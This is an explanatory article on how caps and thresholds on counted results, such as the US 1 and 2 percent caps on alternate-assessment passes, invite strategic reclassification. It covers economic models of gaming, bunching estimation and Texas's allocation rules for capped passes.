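# Caps and Thresholds on Counted Results, and How They Change Classification and Reporting

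## How an event becomes a counted result

Many official figures leave out some of the events they describe. A school system may accept only a limited number of passes on an easier test. A safety regulator may count only accidents above a set severity, and a law on artificial intelligence (AI) may cover only models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. These limits are called caps and thresholds. They matter because the people who report the figures often also classify the cases.

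*Strategic reclassification* means moving a case to another category because of how that category is counted, when nothing about the case has changed. For example, a school can raise its pass rate by moving some pupils to a different test instead of teaching them more. Most of the evidence about strategic reclassification comes from school testing in the United States and England, where governments have long attached consequences to results. Rules for counting AI incidents and for sorting AI models by dangerous capability are much newer.

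### One pupil's test result

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required US states that took federal aid for disadvantaged pupils to test children in reading and mathematics and judge schools on the results. Each state set its own standard of *proficiency*, the level of performance needed to pass. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 briefing *Alternate Assessments for Students with Disabilities* gives the example of addition facts up to 20, for which one state might require 80 percent accuracy and another 90 percent. A child who gets 85 percent right would be proficient in the first state but not in the second.

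*Adequate yearly progress* (AYP) was the yearly test for the school itself. The state set a target percentage of proficient pupils, and the school had to reach it for its pupils as a whole and for each of several subgroups, such as pupils from low-income families, pupils with disabilities and the larger ethnic groups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)*, the target was the same for every subgroup and had to rise to 100 percent by 2014. A subgroup below the target could still pass if the share of its pupils who were not proficient had fallen by a tenth since the year before. Schools that received the federal aid and missed AYP two years in a row faced consequences that grew more serious with each further miss. On the 2007–08 test scores, about 35 percent of public schools missed AYP, with state rates ranging from 7 to 80 percent.

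States offer an *alternate assessment* for pupils with the most significant cognitive disabilities, who cannot sensibly take the ordinary test. It has different achievement standards and may consist of a portfolio of work or a teacher's observations. The *IEP team*, the group of school staff and parents who write a disabled pupil's individualized education program, chooses which test the pupil takes.

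Suppose a ten-year-old with a severe cognitive disability took the alternate assessment under the old law and did well. Her performance is the event. Her IEP team had already classified her by choosing that test, under criteria written by her state because federal law did not define a significant cognitive disability. A cut score then turned her performance into the word "proficient". Passes on the alternate assessment could count only up to 1 percent of all pupils in the tested grades, so if her district had more, someone had to choose which passes to treat as failures. In its guidance, the U.S. Department of Education told districts to enter such a result as not proficient in every subgroup to which the pupil belonged. Her parents received the real score, and nobody had to tell them if her result was recorded differently in the official figures. Finally, the school's totals were compared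 with the AYP target. In a subgroup of 30 pupils, one extra failure lowers the pass rate by more than three percentage points, which could be enough to miss the target.

### Four kinds of rule

The rule that turned the girl's pass into a failure is a *cap on counted results*, which is a maximum number or share of results of one kind that may enter a reported figure. Results above the maximum either drop out or count as failures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), states had to count the excess passes as non-proficient scores. A district with 10,000 pupils in the tested grades could count 100 passes on the alternate assessment. It could give that test to 150 pupils, and if only 100 passed, all of those passes would count.

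A *participation cap* limits the share of cases that may go into a category, whatever their results. The US rule now takes this form. The regulation in force, published in the eCFR, allows a state to give the alternate assessment to at most 1.0 percent of the pupils it assesses in a subject. If a state assesses 100,000 pupils in a subject, the 1,001st pupil to take the alternate assessment puts the state over the cap, even if she fails.

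A *threshold* is a value at which a case begins to count, or at which a total triggers a consequence. The cut score for proficiency is a threshold for one pupil, and the AYP target is a threshold for a school. Whether a pupil meets the cut score doesn't depend on how many others pass. A cap makes the value of each pass depend on the number of passes in the rest of the district, which no teacher can know on the day of the test.

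The *minimum group size* is the number of pupils a subgroup must have before a state judges its results separately. All4Ed's *N Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018) lists the numbers that states chose under the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the successor to No Child Left Behind. Illinois judged a subgroup once it had 20 pupils, and California once it had 30, though both published results for groups about half that size or smaller. States set a minimum because percentages for tiny groups vary widely from year to year and can identify individual children. The Pennsylvania Department of Education's *Description of Minimum N* gives both reasons for having a minimum and explains why the state lowered its own from 30 to 20. That change alone made groups of 20 to 29 pupils large enough to be judged separately.

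States choose the minimum group size partly by custom. *Complicating "Statistical Soundness"* (2025), a study of the ESSA plans, found that state agencies cited past practice and other states' choices as well as statistical expertise. Olson and Jacobson (2006) reported on an Associated Press analysis that concluded many schools were escaping accountability for racial or ethnic subgroups under the minimums of the time. A pupil whose subgroup is too small still counts in the results for all pupils and for any other subgroup large enough to judge.

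### Changing the figure and not the outcome

A reporter subject to one of these rules can respond in several ways without changing the underlying events. The simplest is to move a case to another category, as when an IEP team assigns a struggling pupil to the alternate assessment because he will pass it. The Department of Education foresaw this, and its guidance presented recounting excess passes as a way to remove the incentive.

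Another method is to exclude the case. No Child Left Behind required schools to test at least 95 percent of their pupils. According to the Congressional Research Service, one purpose of such a requirement is to reduce the temptation for staff to discourage likely low scorers from turning up. Exclusion can also be legal. A state may leave out pupils who have attended a school for less than a year, so the date of enrolment can determine whether a pupil is counted.

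Reporters can also merge or split cases. A school might have 12 pupils of one ethnic group in each of two grades, in a state with a minimum group size of 20. Neither grade has enough of these pupils to be judged separately, but pooling the grades makes a group of 24. Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light* shows that pooling across grades, school years or ethnic groups strongly affects which pupils the system covers. The state, rather than the school, usually makes the pooling rules. Decisions about how to count incidents tend to be made at a lower level, where an operator may log three failures from a single fault as three incidents or as one.

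The people who record events have similar discretion over dates. A police force judged on the share of crimes it solves can delay recording a complaint until it has solved the case. An accident on the last day of December can end up in the next year's total.

The least obvious response, possible only with caps, is to choose which cases fill the limited places. The Congressional Research Service describes four methods that states could use to decide which excess passes became failures. Under the one called "strategic", officials pick pupils who belong to few subgroups, or to subgroups in no danger of missing the target, so that each failure does the least damage. The pupils' answers and the number of passes turned into failures stay the same, yet a school may meet AYP that would have missed it under a random draw. The briefing warned that the method was hard to carry out and that people might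 think it unethical. The method was public, since the Department's guidance referred states to the paper that set out all four.

### Why one record rarely settles the matter

A boy fails the general test one year and passes the alternate assessment the next. His team may have corrected a mistake, because he had always met the state's definition of who qualifies and the general test could not measure what he knew. The team may have moved him because the school needed passes. Someone may have falsified the evidence about his disability. He may also have learned a great deal in the meantime, but the two scores can't show this because they come from different tests. In every case, his file shows the same new category and better result.

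Unlike fraud, which puts something false into the record, strategic reclassification can rest entirely on true statements and permitted choices. It differs from an honest correction in its motive. A change is strategic if the team would not have made it had both tests counted alike, but no form records whether that is so. Motives can also be mixed. A parent may want to spare a child a distressing exam while the head teacher wants the pass, and both sign the same page. It is even harder to detect a school leaving a wrong label in place because correcting it would hurt the figures, since this creates no new entry.

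Tighter definitions help up to a point. Under the current regulation in the eCFR, a team may not place a pupil in the alternate category solely because of low past scores, and the pupil must need "extensive, direct individualized instruction and substantial supports". This rules out the most obvious manipulation, but the team must still judge what is extensive and what is substantial, as it probably would under any rule about children. Evidence of strategic behaviour therefore has to come from patterns across many records, such as a burst of reclassification just after a rule changes, or one confined to schools close to their target.

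### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Discussions of this problem usually paraphrase two maxims. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording of both. The American social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that the more weight a numerical indicator carries in decisions about society, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to distort whatever it was supposed to track. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about attempts to steer the economy through the money supply, made the narrower claim that a regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers lean on it as a means of control. Goodhart (2006) kept that wording. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the better-known line, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to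 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was paraphrasing Goodhart.

For caps, Campbell's law implies that the more serious the consequences attached to a capped figure, the more pressure there will be to distort the classifications behind it. Campbell's own examples included American police forces that, during a national crackdown on crime, under-recorded offences and downgraded others to less serious classes. But the law concerns only how much people use an indicator, so it doesn't predict which way classifications will shift, by how much, or whether a cap reduces or increases that distortion. A cap can, for example, remove the reward for one more pass on an easier test, and with it the reason to move one more pupil to that test.

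Goodhart's law is about what can be inferred from a measure, and it can apply even when everyone acts in good faith. Before any limit existed, the share of pupils on an alternate test might have been a fair guide to how common severe disabilities were. Once officials manage that share toward a limit, it may reflect the limit instead, even if the share itself stays the same. The law does not predict how quickly this happens or who causes it, and Goodhart's wording, "will tend to", is much weaker than Strathern's "ceases".

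Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the simplest, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky error. In the second, a measure pushed to extremes can enter a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In the third, a regulator's own intervention can break the link between the measure and the goal. In the fourth, people can manipulate the measure to serve their own aims. The paper places Campbell's law in this last group, and strategic reclassification belongs there too. A figure that has become less informative is not by itself evidence of gaming, because random error can have the same effect. For example, the schools that barely clear an AYP target will include some that had a lucky year, and their pass rates will overstate what their pupils know even if nobody has reclassified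 a single child.

### Counting successes and counting failures

The school caps mostly limit counted successes. A school gains by placing a pupil where she will pass, but that gain shrinks or vanishes once the district has filled its allowance. Incident rules count failures, so a company that must report accidents above a certain severity gains by grading one just below the threshold. It has no allowance to fill, so its incentive is always to keep accidents out of the count. A cap would also affect the two kinds of figure differently. Once a cap on successes is full, another success adds nothing to the total. If a regulator capped the number of incidents that could count against a company, whether in aviation or under the still-differing definitions of an AI incident, the official figure would omit every failure beyond the cap.

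## What theory predicts when only some results count

A school deciding whether to move a pupil to an easier test weighs the benefit of one more pass in the official figures against the drawbacks, which may include paperwork, an argument with a doubtful parent, the chance of an audit, and the discomfort of signing a form that staff don't quite believe. A cap on counted results changes only the benefit. A small model shows how many moves a cap prevents, and when it prevents none.

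### Ten pupils and four places

Suppose ten pupils would fail the ordinary test and pass the easier one, but none of them belongs on the easier test. Moving pupil *i* to the easier test costs *c*ᵢ, which ranges from 1 for the most plausible case to 10 for the least. Each pass that counts is worth *b* = 6.5 to whoever gets the credit, and at most *K* passes on the easier test count.

With no cap, moving a pupil is profitable if the move costs less than 6.5, so six pupils move. Their passes are worth 39 and the moves cost 21, for a profit of 18.

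When *K* = 4, a single official deciding for the whole district moves the four cheapest pupils and stops, because a fifth pass would earn nothing. Her passes are worth 26 and her moves cost 10, for a profit of 16. The cap cuts reclassification by a third but lowers the district's profit by only 2, because the fifth and sixth pupils were barely worth moving without it.

The result changes if the pupils attend ten separate schools, each school decides alone, and the district draws the four counted passes at random. When *n* schools each move a pupil, and *n* is more than four, each pass counts with probability 4/*n* and is worth 26/*n* on average. With five schools that is 26/5 = 5.2, so the fifth school, whose cost is 5, still moves its pupil. A sixth school would expect about 4.3 against a cost of 6, so it stays out, and five pupils are moved even though only four passes count.

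The fifth school gains 0.2 on average, but by joining it cuts the expected winnings of each of the other four from 6.5 to 5.2, a combined loss of 5.2. It has no reason to care about that loss, just as a single fishing boat has no reason to spare a shared stock. The overuse gets worse when moves cost less. If every move cost 2.5, all ten schools would join the draw, because even with ten in it a pass is worth 2.6. Together they would spend 25 to win 26. The cap would hold the reported figure at four passes but leave ten children on the wrong test, as many as with no cap.

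Pupils who do belong on the easier test also use up places. If there are three of them and all pass, an official who controls everything has one place left and moves one other pupil. Ten separate schools move three. The third school to move a pupil expects a gain of 26/6, or about 4.3, against a cost of 3, while a fourth would expect about 3.7 against a cost of 4. There are then six passes for four places, and on average the draw turns one of the three legitimate passes into a failure.

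The model assumes that every counted pass is equally valuable, which was rarely true under AYP. One more pass could bring a school that was one short up to its target, but it made no difference to a school twenty short or twenty above. Schools near their targets therefore had reason to accept greater drawbacks for an extra pass than other schools did.

### Hiding failures under three penalty rules

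A company's gain from hiding an incident depends on how the penalty grows with the number of incidents. Suppose a regulator can choose among three rules. Under the first, it charges 10 for each incident. Under the second, it charges nothing until the total reaches *T* = 5, then imposes a single penalty of 50. Under the third, it charges 10 for each of the first *K* = 5 incidents and nothing for the rest, so nobody pays more than 50. A company with five incidents owes 50 under all three rules, but hiding one incident saves it 50 under the second rule and 10 under the other two.

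| Incidents so far | 10 per incident | 50 once the total reaches five | 10 per incident, at most 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Under the trigger, hiding an incident is most valuable when the total has just reached five, because hiding one saves the whole 50. At six, the company must hide two incidents to save anything, so each is worth 25. At seven, it must hide three, worth about 17 each. If hiding costs 20 per incident, companies with five or six incidents will report four, and companies with seven will report seven. A manager may also hide an incident before the total reaches five. If she has four incidents in November, sees a 30 percent chance of exactly one more by year's end, and doubts she could hide that one, hiding the fourth is worth 15 to her.

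With a ceiling, a company saves nothing by hiding or preventing its sixth incident. The savings in the table apply to both concealment and prevention, since either one lowers the count by one. A company past the ceiling has no financial reason to conceal its next accident or to avoid it, so a regulator might get franker reports from the worst performers but also more accidents. Near the ceiling, companies still have some motive to hide incidents. A company with six could save 10 by hiding two of them, which would be worthwhile if hiding them cost less than 5 each.

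Whether a company repairs its equipment or edits its log depends on the cost of each as well as on the penalty. If preventing an incident costs 8 and hiding one costs 3, a company charged 10 per recorded incident will hide incidents. If an inspectorate raises the cost of hiding above 8, the company will prevent them instead, even though the charge is the same.

### What to look for in the records

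Where enough pupils are worth moving, counted passes should rise to the cap and stop there. A district can also be at the cap because it has that many pupils with severe disabilities, so a single year's total is weak evidence that it moved pupils to fill the cap. A total that follows the cap up or down when officials change it is stronger evidence. In the model, raising the cap from four places to five adds a fifth pupil, but raising it from six to eight changes nothing because only six pupils are worth moving.

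When many schools share a cap, they should compete for the places under it. Passes should then exceed places, especially where schools can easily reclassify students, and officials can be expected to start caring about who gets the places. Texas, for instance, had rules for deciding which passes would count. An official who controls every student's classification has no reason to produce more passes than the cap allows, so districts that centralise the decision should exceed it by less.

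*Displacement* is the movement of cases from a capped or counted category into a nearby one that is uncapped or uncounted. It appears in the model if we add another easy test that has no cap but costs 1 more for each move. The official fills her four places and moves the fifth pupil to the uncapped test at a cost of 6, which is still less than 6.5. She does not move the sixth, who would cost 7. A researcher who looked only at the capped test would see reclassification fall from six pupils to four, although it actually fell to five.

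In the trigger example, many companies report four incidents and almost none report five or six. This is *bunching*, an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a threshold with a gap on the other side.

### Measuring a pile-up

Economists estimate bunching by comparing the values people report with the values they would have reported if there were no threshold. The difficulty is that nobody observes the second set. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, construct it from the rest of the distribution. They sort cases into narrow bins and count the number *n*ⱼ in each bin *j*. They set aside the bins near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to all the others, and use the curve to fill in the count *n̂*ⱼ that each missing bin would have had. Excess bunching is the difference, added up over the bins they set aside on the favourable side:

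*B* = Σ (*n*ⱼ − *n̂*ⱼ)

Suppose a state caps each district at 1 percent of pupils on the alternate assessment. The curve predicts 46 districts at 0.9 percent and 44 at 1.0 percent, but the actual counts are 60 and 70, an excess of 14 + 26 = 40 districts. Above the cap, the curve predicts 42 districts at 1.1 percent and 40 at 1.2 percent, but the actual counts are 20 and 22, so 40 are missing. The match suggests that districts moved from above the cap to at or just below it, rather than, for example, dropping out of the data.

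The estimate depends on the distribution being smooth without the threshold. Round numbers break that assumption because people favour them anyway, so Kleven and Waseem use a separate version of the method when a round number coincides with a cutoff. Small districts break it too, because a district that tests 200 pupils can only change its share in steps of half a percentage point. The method also works only if the threshold doesn't affect the bins outside the gap, since those bins determine the curve. Researchers choose the width of the gap and the shape of the curve. Kleven and Waseem picked values that gave a credible curve, then checked whether other values changed the answer.

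Even a perfect estimate does not show how people crossed the threshold. A district can get under the 1 percent cap by returning pupils to the ordinary test, which may be what the regulator wanted. Exam scores are easier to interpret. When New York pupils' scores cluster at the pass mark and the teachers who grade them know where it is, there are few innocent explanations.

Kleven and Waseem applied the method to the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at the rate for its bracket, so crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax on all of it. Economists call such a jump a *notch*. If the rate rises from 5 to 6 percent above 100,000 rupees, a person who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, and one who earns 100,500 keeps 94,470. Anyone who earns between 100,000 and about 101,060 rupees would keep more by earning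 exactly 100,000, so theory predicts that nobody will report an income in that range.

*Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* found sharp pile-ups of taxpayers just below tax notches. Yet about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed with incomes just above a notch had not moved, even though earning less would have left them with more after tax. The paper uses these people to correct its estimate of how strongly taxpayers respond. If only a tenth of those who should respond do so, the response without obstacles would be ten times as large. Experienced filers made the mistake less often, so a new threshold may look harmless in its first years and cause more distortion once people have learned where it is.

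The Pakistani data also contain a close parallel to reclassification. The tax office treated people as self-employed, and taxed them at much higher rates, if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found too many people just under half and too few just over. People near that line could save tax by shifting income out of the self-employment category. At the ordinary notches, bunching alone could not show whether people earned less or only reported less. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income there with the wages that third parties reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real.

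Later work makes a small pile-up even weaker evidence of a small response. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, by Anagol, Davids and colleagues, models people who get only occasional chances to change their income, so they land near a cutoff instead of exactly on it. Its simulations suggest that, with such obstacles, the usual methods can underestimate how strongly people respond and overstate how precise the estimate is. A school that can move only one or two pupils a year is in much the same position.

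### Why borderline cases move first

The model assumed that costs rose from 1 to 10. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) offers a reason for that ordering. A sender knows his own type, a number between 0 and 1, and wants a receiver to believe it is higher. He may claim any number, but lying has a cost, and each further step from the truth adds more to that cost than the last. The cost may come from audits, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. If classification works like this, a team will relabel a pupil who almost qualifies long before it relabels one who clearly does not.

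In the equilibria that Kartik studies, nearly every sender exaggerates. Low types still make distinct claims, so the receiver can work out the truth behind them. High types have no higher claims left to make, so they crowd together on the highest ones, where she cannot tell them apart. Because she expects exaggeration and discounts for it, she would underestimate a sender who told the truth. Claims approach the truth when the penalty for lying becomes very large, and many types crowd together at the top when it is close to zero.

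Two of these assumptions fit schools badly. One is that whoever reads the official figures can discount them, but the AYP formula counted every pass in full. The other is that the sender knows the truth, as in Kartik's model. The members of an IEP team often do not know whether a child's disability counts as "significant", and two careful psychologists may disagree. If the team is unsure, a reward for one answer can tip the decision without anyone lying, so whatever deters lying does not prevent it. Reclassification of ambiguous cases may therefore be more common than a model like Kartik's would suggest.

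### Raising the bar

A regulator who expects people to cheat a little can demand more than she needs. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, work out when this succeeds. In their model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and another, called Contestant, may then change his features at a cost. Jury wants to judge him correctly by his original features. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he will change his features only if that costs less than 2.

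Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, which studies have linked to success at school. Parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose a book costs 0.1 and the school wants children whose homes had at least 50 books to begin with. Parents will buy up to 19 more, because a twentieth would bring the total cost to 2. If the school asks for 69, a family with 50 books buys 19 and gets in, and a family with 49 gives up. The school sorts everyone correctly, but many deserving families have to buy books they don't need.

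This approach depends on knowing what each book costs a family. If some families pay 0.2 per book, they will buy at most nine, and a deserving family with 55 books stays out. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) notes that researchers typically assume everyone faces the same costs and the rule-maker knows them. *Oneshot strategic classification under unknown costs* (2024) describes exact knowledge of people's responses as a key assumption of most of the field. That assumption is far from true in schools, where reclassification is easier in a building with a determined head teacher than in one with a stubborn psychologist.

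A more basic mismatch is that Jury and Contestant are different people, whereas an IEP team gathers the evidence, applies the criterion and includes staff of the school that gains from the answer. A stricter written criterion may therefore only lead the team to word its paperwork more emphatically. Hardt and colleagues' model also has no cap, so accepting one Contestant never takes a place from another.

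People who fall short of a standard can also try to meet it honestly. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can manipulate a score, truly improve, or do nothing. Improving is harder than manipulating but tends to raise the score more. Someone just below the threshold is tempted to manipulate, because either choice would probably get her over it and manipulation is easier. Someone further down may need the larger gain from real improvement. A firm that foresees this sets a stricter threshold, and more unqualified people choose to improve. The finding supports strict definitions where people can improve, but it does not extend to categories such as significant cognitive disability, which a child cannot enter or leave by studying.

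### The work that nobody counts

Reclassifying pupils and teaching them draw on the same staff time. A school can raise its figures by bringing a pupil up to the pass mark, but when only passes count, it gains only from pupils who can reach that mark. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago schools after the No Child Left Behind Act and after a similar local reform in 1996. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the least academically advantaged, as one would expect if teachers concentrated on children within reach of the standard. For a child far below it, teaching may take more staff time than a counted pass is worth to the school, and moving the child to a different test may take less. Schools may therefore be most tempted to move the children who gain least from the extra teaching.

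The general theory is by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer can measure one part of a job but not another, as when a test captures basic skills and misses curiosity or clear writing. The worker's pay rises by a fixed amount α for each unit of measured performance. The best rate is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *s*) / (1 + a term for risk and measurement error)

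where *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of the same effort on the unmeasured one, and *s* is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort drives out. If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 8 and *s* is a half, the top line is 6. If *s* is 1, it drops to 2. When the tasks compete fully and the unmeasured one is essential, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage with no bonus is best, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

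Placing each pupil on the right test is unmeasured work of this kind. The theory therefore suggests lowering the stakes as an alternative to a cap. In the ten-pupil model, cutting the value of a pass from 6.5 to 3.5 without a cap reduces the moves from six to three, one fewer than under the cap of four. It also turns no legitimate pass into a failure. But lower stakes also weaken the reward for good teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who manipulate the measure, and treat the resulting waste as a further reason for weaker incentives.

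Their model assumes pay that rises in a straight line, so it can't describe the jump at an AYP target or the flat stretch beyond a cap. It also leaves out professional ethics. In the model, a worker on a fixed wage is indifferent among tasks and does what the employer prefers. A special education teacher, however, may have firm views about which test suits a child and stick to them regardless of what the state pays for.

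### Keeping the rule secret

If people exploit a rule because they know it, a regulator might stop disclosing it. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, test the idea in a model with two tasks. They explicitly count exploiting classification rules to improve apparent performance as gaming.

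In one model, a worker finds one of two tasks easier, and only he knows which. His employer wants effort on both. If she announces a linear reward for each task, or offers a menu of such contracts, she cannot get both workers who prefer the first task and workers who prefer the second to put effort into both. She can instead commit to tossing a coin, after the work is done, to decide which task earns the higher rate. A worker who dislikes risk will then spread his effort to protect himself. The coin toss beats every announced scheme if, for instance, the worker only slightly prefers one task. It does worse if he hardly minds risk, if the employer already knows his preferences, or if she has little need for balanced effort.

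A random draw for places under a shared cap works in a similar way. In the ten-pupil model, the fifth school has an 80 percent chance of gaining 1.5 and a 20 percent chance of losing 5. The average is slightly positive, but a cautious school would stay out, and the number of moves would fall to four. A school that will miss its AYP target without the pass has little to lose and may well take the risk, so the draw mainly deters schools that have less need of the pass.

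Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), people who can't see the rule estimate it from examples. Manheim lists secrecy, random choice and choosing the measure afterwards as possible defences, but warns that each raises problems of fairness and transparency. Secrecy is also impractical in professional classification, because an IEP team cannot apply criteria it hasn't seen. However, a state can publish the criteria and keep secret which files it will audit, which makes a doubtful placement riskier.

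## The US caps on alternate test scores, as written and as applied

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Education settled on the first federal cap on alternate-assessment passes in December 2002, at 0.5 percent of pupils in the tested grades. It based the figure on estimates of how many people have a moderate, severe or profound intellectual disability. It also proposed to define eligible pupils as those at least three standard deviations below average in both intellectual functioning and everyday skills. Many commenters objected that the share of such children varied from place to place and that the definition relied on IQ tests. The Department doubled the cap to 1 percent and dropped the definition. From December 2003 each state wrote its own criteria, so eligibility varied by state under the same cap.

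### The 1 percent cap on passes

The U.S. Department of Education's *Alternate Achievement Standards for Students with the Most Significant Cognitive Disabilities* (2005) is the official guide to the 2003 rule. It explains that the 1 percent cap on passes applied to districts and states but not to schools, because some districts teach most of these pupils in one or two specialised schools. The Department said it aimed "to protect IEP teams from pressure to assign low-performing students" to tests and curricula that were too narrow for them.

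That protection was indirect, since an IEP team decides about one child and the cap applied to the whole district. The Department warned in its guidance that if a district let its schools overuse the test, many extra failures would fall on the schools that gave it. It suggested that districts train their staff, monitor placements and, if they wished, give each school an early estimate of how many pupils were likely to take the test. It added that a reasonable expectation was no more than 9 percent of pupils in special education. So although the rule did not limit how many pupils took the test, a district could still present it to a school as an expected number of test-takers.

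In the guidance's example, a district has 10,000 pupils in the tested grades and 150 of them pass the alternate assessment, so 50 passes exceed the cap and must be counted as failures. If one of the 50 belongs to a Hispanic pupil from a low-income family, it counts as a failure in the results for all pupils, Hispanic pupils, low-income pupils and pupils with disabilities. The pupil's result must also be the same in the school's, district's and state's figures, so a school cannot count as a pass a result that its district counts as a failure.

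One way to choose the 50 is to spread them over schools in proportion to their passes. The guidance illustrates this with four schools, but its rounded figures do not add up for each school. School A starts with 50 passes and ends with 35 passes and 17 failures, a total of 52 pupils. The district must count 50 of its 150 passes, or a third, as failures, so schools A and B should each lose 16.7 passes and schools C and D 8.3 each, which round to 17, 17, 8 and 8.

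| School | Passes earned | Guidance: passes kept + failures | Recalculated: passes kept + failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 + 17 = 52 | 33 + 17 = 50 |
| B | 50 | 35 + 17 = 52 | 33 + 17 = 50 |
| C | 25 | 15 + 8 = 23 | 17 + 8 = 25 |
| D | 25 | 15 + 8 = 23 | 17 + 8 = 25 |
| District | 150 | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 50 = 150 |

In principle, the public could see the adjustment, because states had to publish the real scores in one part of their report cards and the adjusted scores in another.

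Districts could also ask their state for permission to exceed the cap, for example because they had a special facility nearby or were so small that a single pupil put them over it. The Congressional Research Service reports that 22 states granted such exceptions in 2005–06, mostly for small amounts. In a few cases, more than 30 percent of pupils with disabilities took the alternate assessment, over three times the share the Department expected. The Department's own study of how states carried out the rule did not record how many states had to turn passes into failures, or how they chose which passes to change, so it can't show how often the cap had any effect.

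### Texas in 2004

Texas tested its pupils only two months after the federal rule became final, and state law differed from it. A Texas IEP team could choose an alternative test for a pupil and set the pass mark (Hoff, 2005, *Texas Stands Behind Own Testing Rule*, Education Week). Almost 10 percent of all pupils took such a test in spring 2004. The federal rule would have counted most of their passes as failures.

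The state's education commissioner granted appeals from schools and districts that had missed their targets solely because of the 1 percent rule. As a result, 431 more districts and 1,312 more schools met AYP. The appeals reduced the number that missed it from 517 to 86 of the state's 1,227 districts, and from about 1,700 to about 400 of its 7,813 schools. State officials argued that schools could not have followed the federal rule without breaking state law.

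Because the pupils, tests and answers were the same in both counts, the gap shows how much a counting rule can change how a school system is judged. It is poor evidence of strategic reclassification in response to the cap, because Texas schools had been choosing tests under state law before the cap existed. It also doesn't show that the original passes meant much, since a team that sets its own pass mark can turn almost any performance into a pass.

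In April 2005 the federal government fined Texas $444,000 for missing a deadline, according to *Education Department Fines Texas for NCLB Violation* (Hoff, 2005). Texas had not told parents before the school year began that they could transfer their children out of struggling schools. The state blamed the delay partly on slow federal answers about special education testing. The fine was not a penalty in the dispute over test scores, which the two governments were still negotiating when the fine was announced.

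### The 2 percent cap and the Texas ranking

Many pupils with disabilities struggle with the ordinary test even though they do not have a significant cognitive disability. In April 2007 the Department let states give some of them a *modified assessment*, which covered the same grade-level material with easier questions or a lower standard for passing. To qualify, a pupil had to be unlikely to reach grade level within the year, even with good teaching. States could count passes on this test for up to 2 percent of all pupils in the tested grades, or about 20 percent of pupils with disabilities. The Congressional Research Service traces the cap to studies estimating that 15 to 22 percent of pupils with disabilities might not reach grade level within a year. The Department acknowledged that it would have liked more studies.

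A district that did not fill its 1 percent cap on alternate assessment passes could use the spare places for passes on the modified assessment, but it could not use spare modified places for the alternate assessment. Together, the two kinds of passes could not exceed 3 percent without an exception.

A district with more modified passes than the cap allowed had to give some up. The Texas Education Agency's *Background Information on 2011 Campus Priority List* (2011) describes how Texas chose which ones. The agency first ranked each district's schools, placing secondary schools at the top and ordering similar schools by their share of pupils in special education, largest first. Districts then had about five weeks to change the order however they liked, and according to the agency's *Federal Cap* (2012), they did not have to justify it. A district could, for example, put first a school that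 would face a heavier sanction if it missed its targets once more.

The agency then filled the available places in three stages:

1. It went down the list and gave each school the passes it needed to meet AYP, if the school had enough of them.
2. It used any remaining places to help the district itself meet AYP.
3. It filled whatever was left at random.

To find out how many modified passes a school needed, the agency calculated the school's results twice, once with all of those passes counted as failures and once with all of them counted as passes. Every subgroup had to reach its target. Suppose a school needed five more passes from pupils in special education and four from pupils still learning English, but only two of its five available modified passes came from English learners. The school would receive none in the first stage, because even with all five, its English learners would be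 two passes short of their target.

The Texas Education Agency's *Examples of the Use of the 2011 Campus Priority List* (2011) contains two worked cases. In both, a district with 500 pupils can count ten passes on the modified test but has twelve, four at each of three schools. The district has ranked the schools in the order A, B, C.

| School | Passes earned | First case: needed | First case: counted | Second case: needed | Second case: counted |
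|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4, meets AYP | 5 | 2, misses |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4, meets AYP | 4 | 4, meets AYP |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2, misses | 4 | 4, meets AYP |

In the first case, every school needs all four of its passes. A and B get theirs, which leaves two places for C, so C misses AYP. If the district had ranked C first, C would have met AYP and B would have missed it.

In the second case A needs five passes and has only four, so it fails whatever the district does, and the ranking makes no difference. The agency therefore skips A and gives B and C four places each. The last two places go to A's pupils, whose passes may still help the district.

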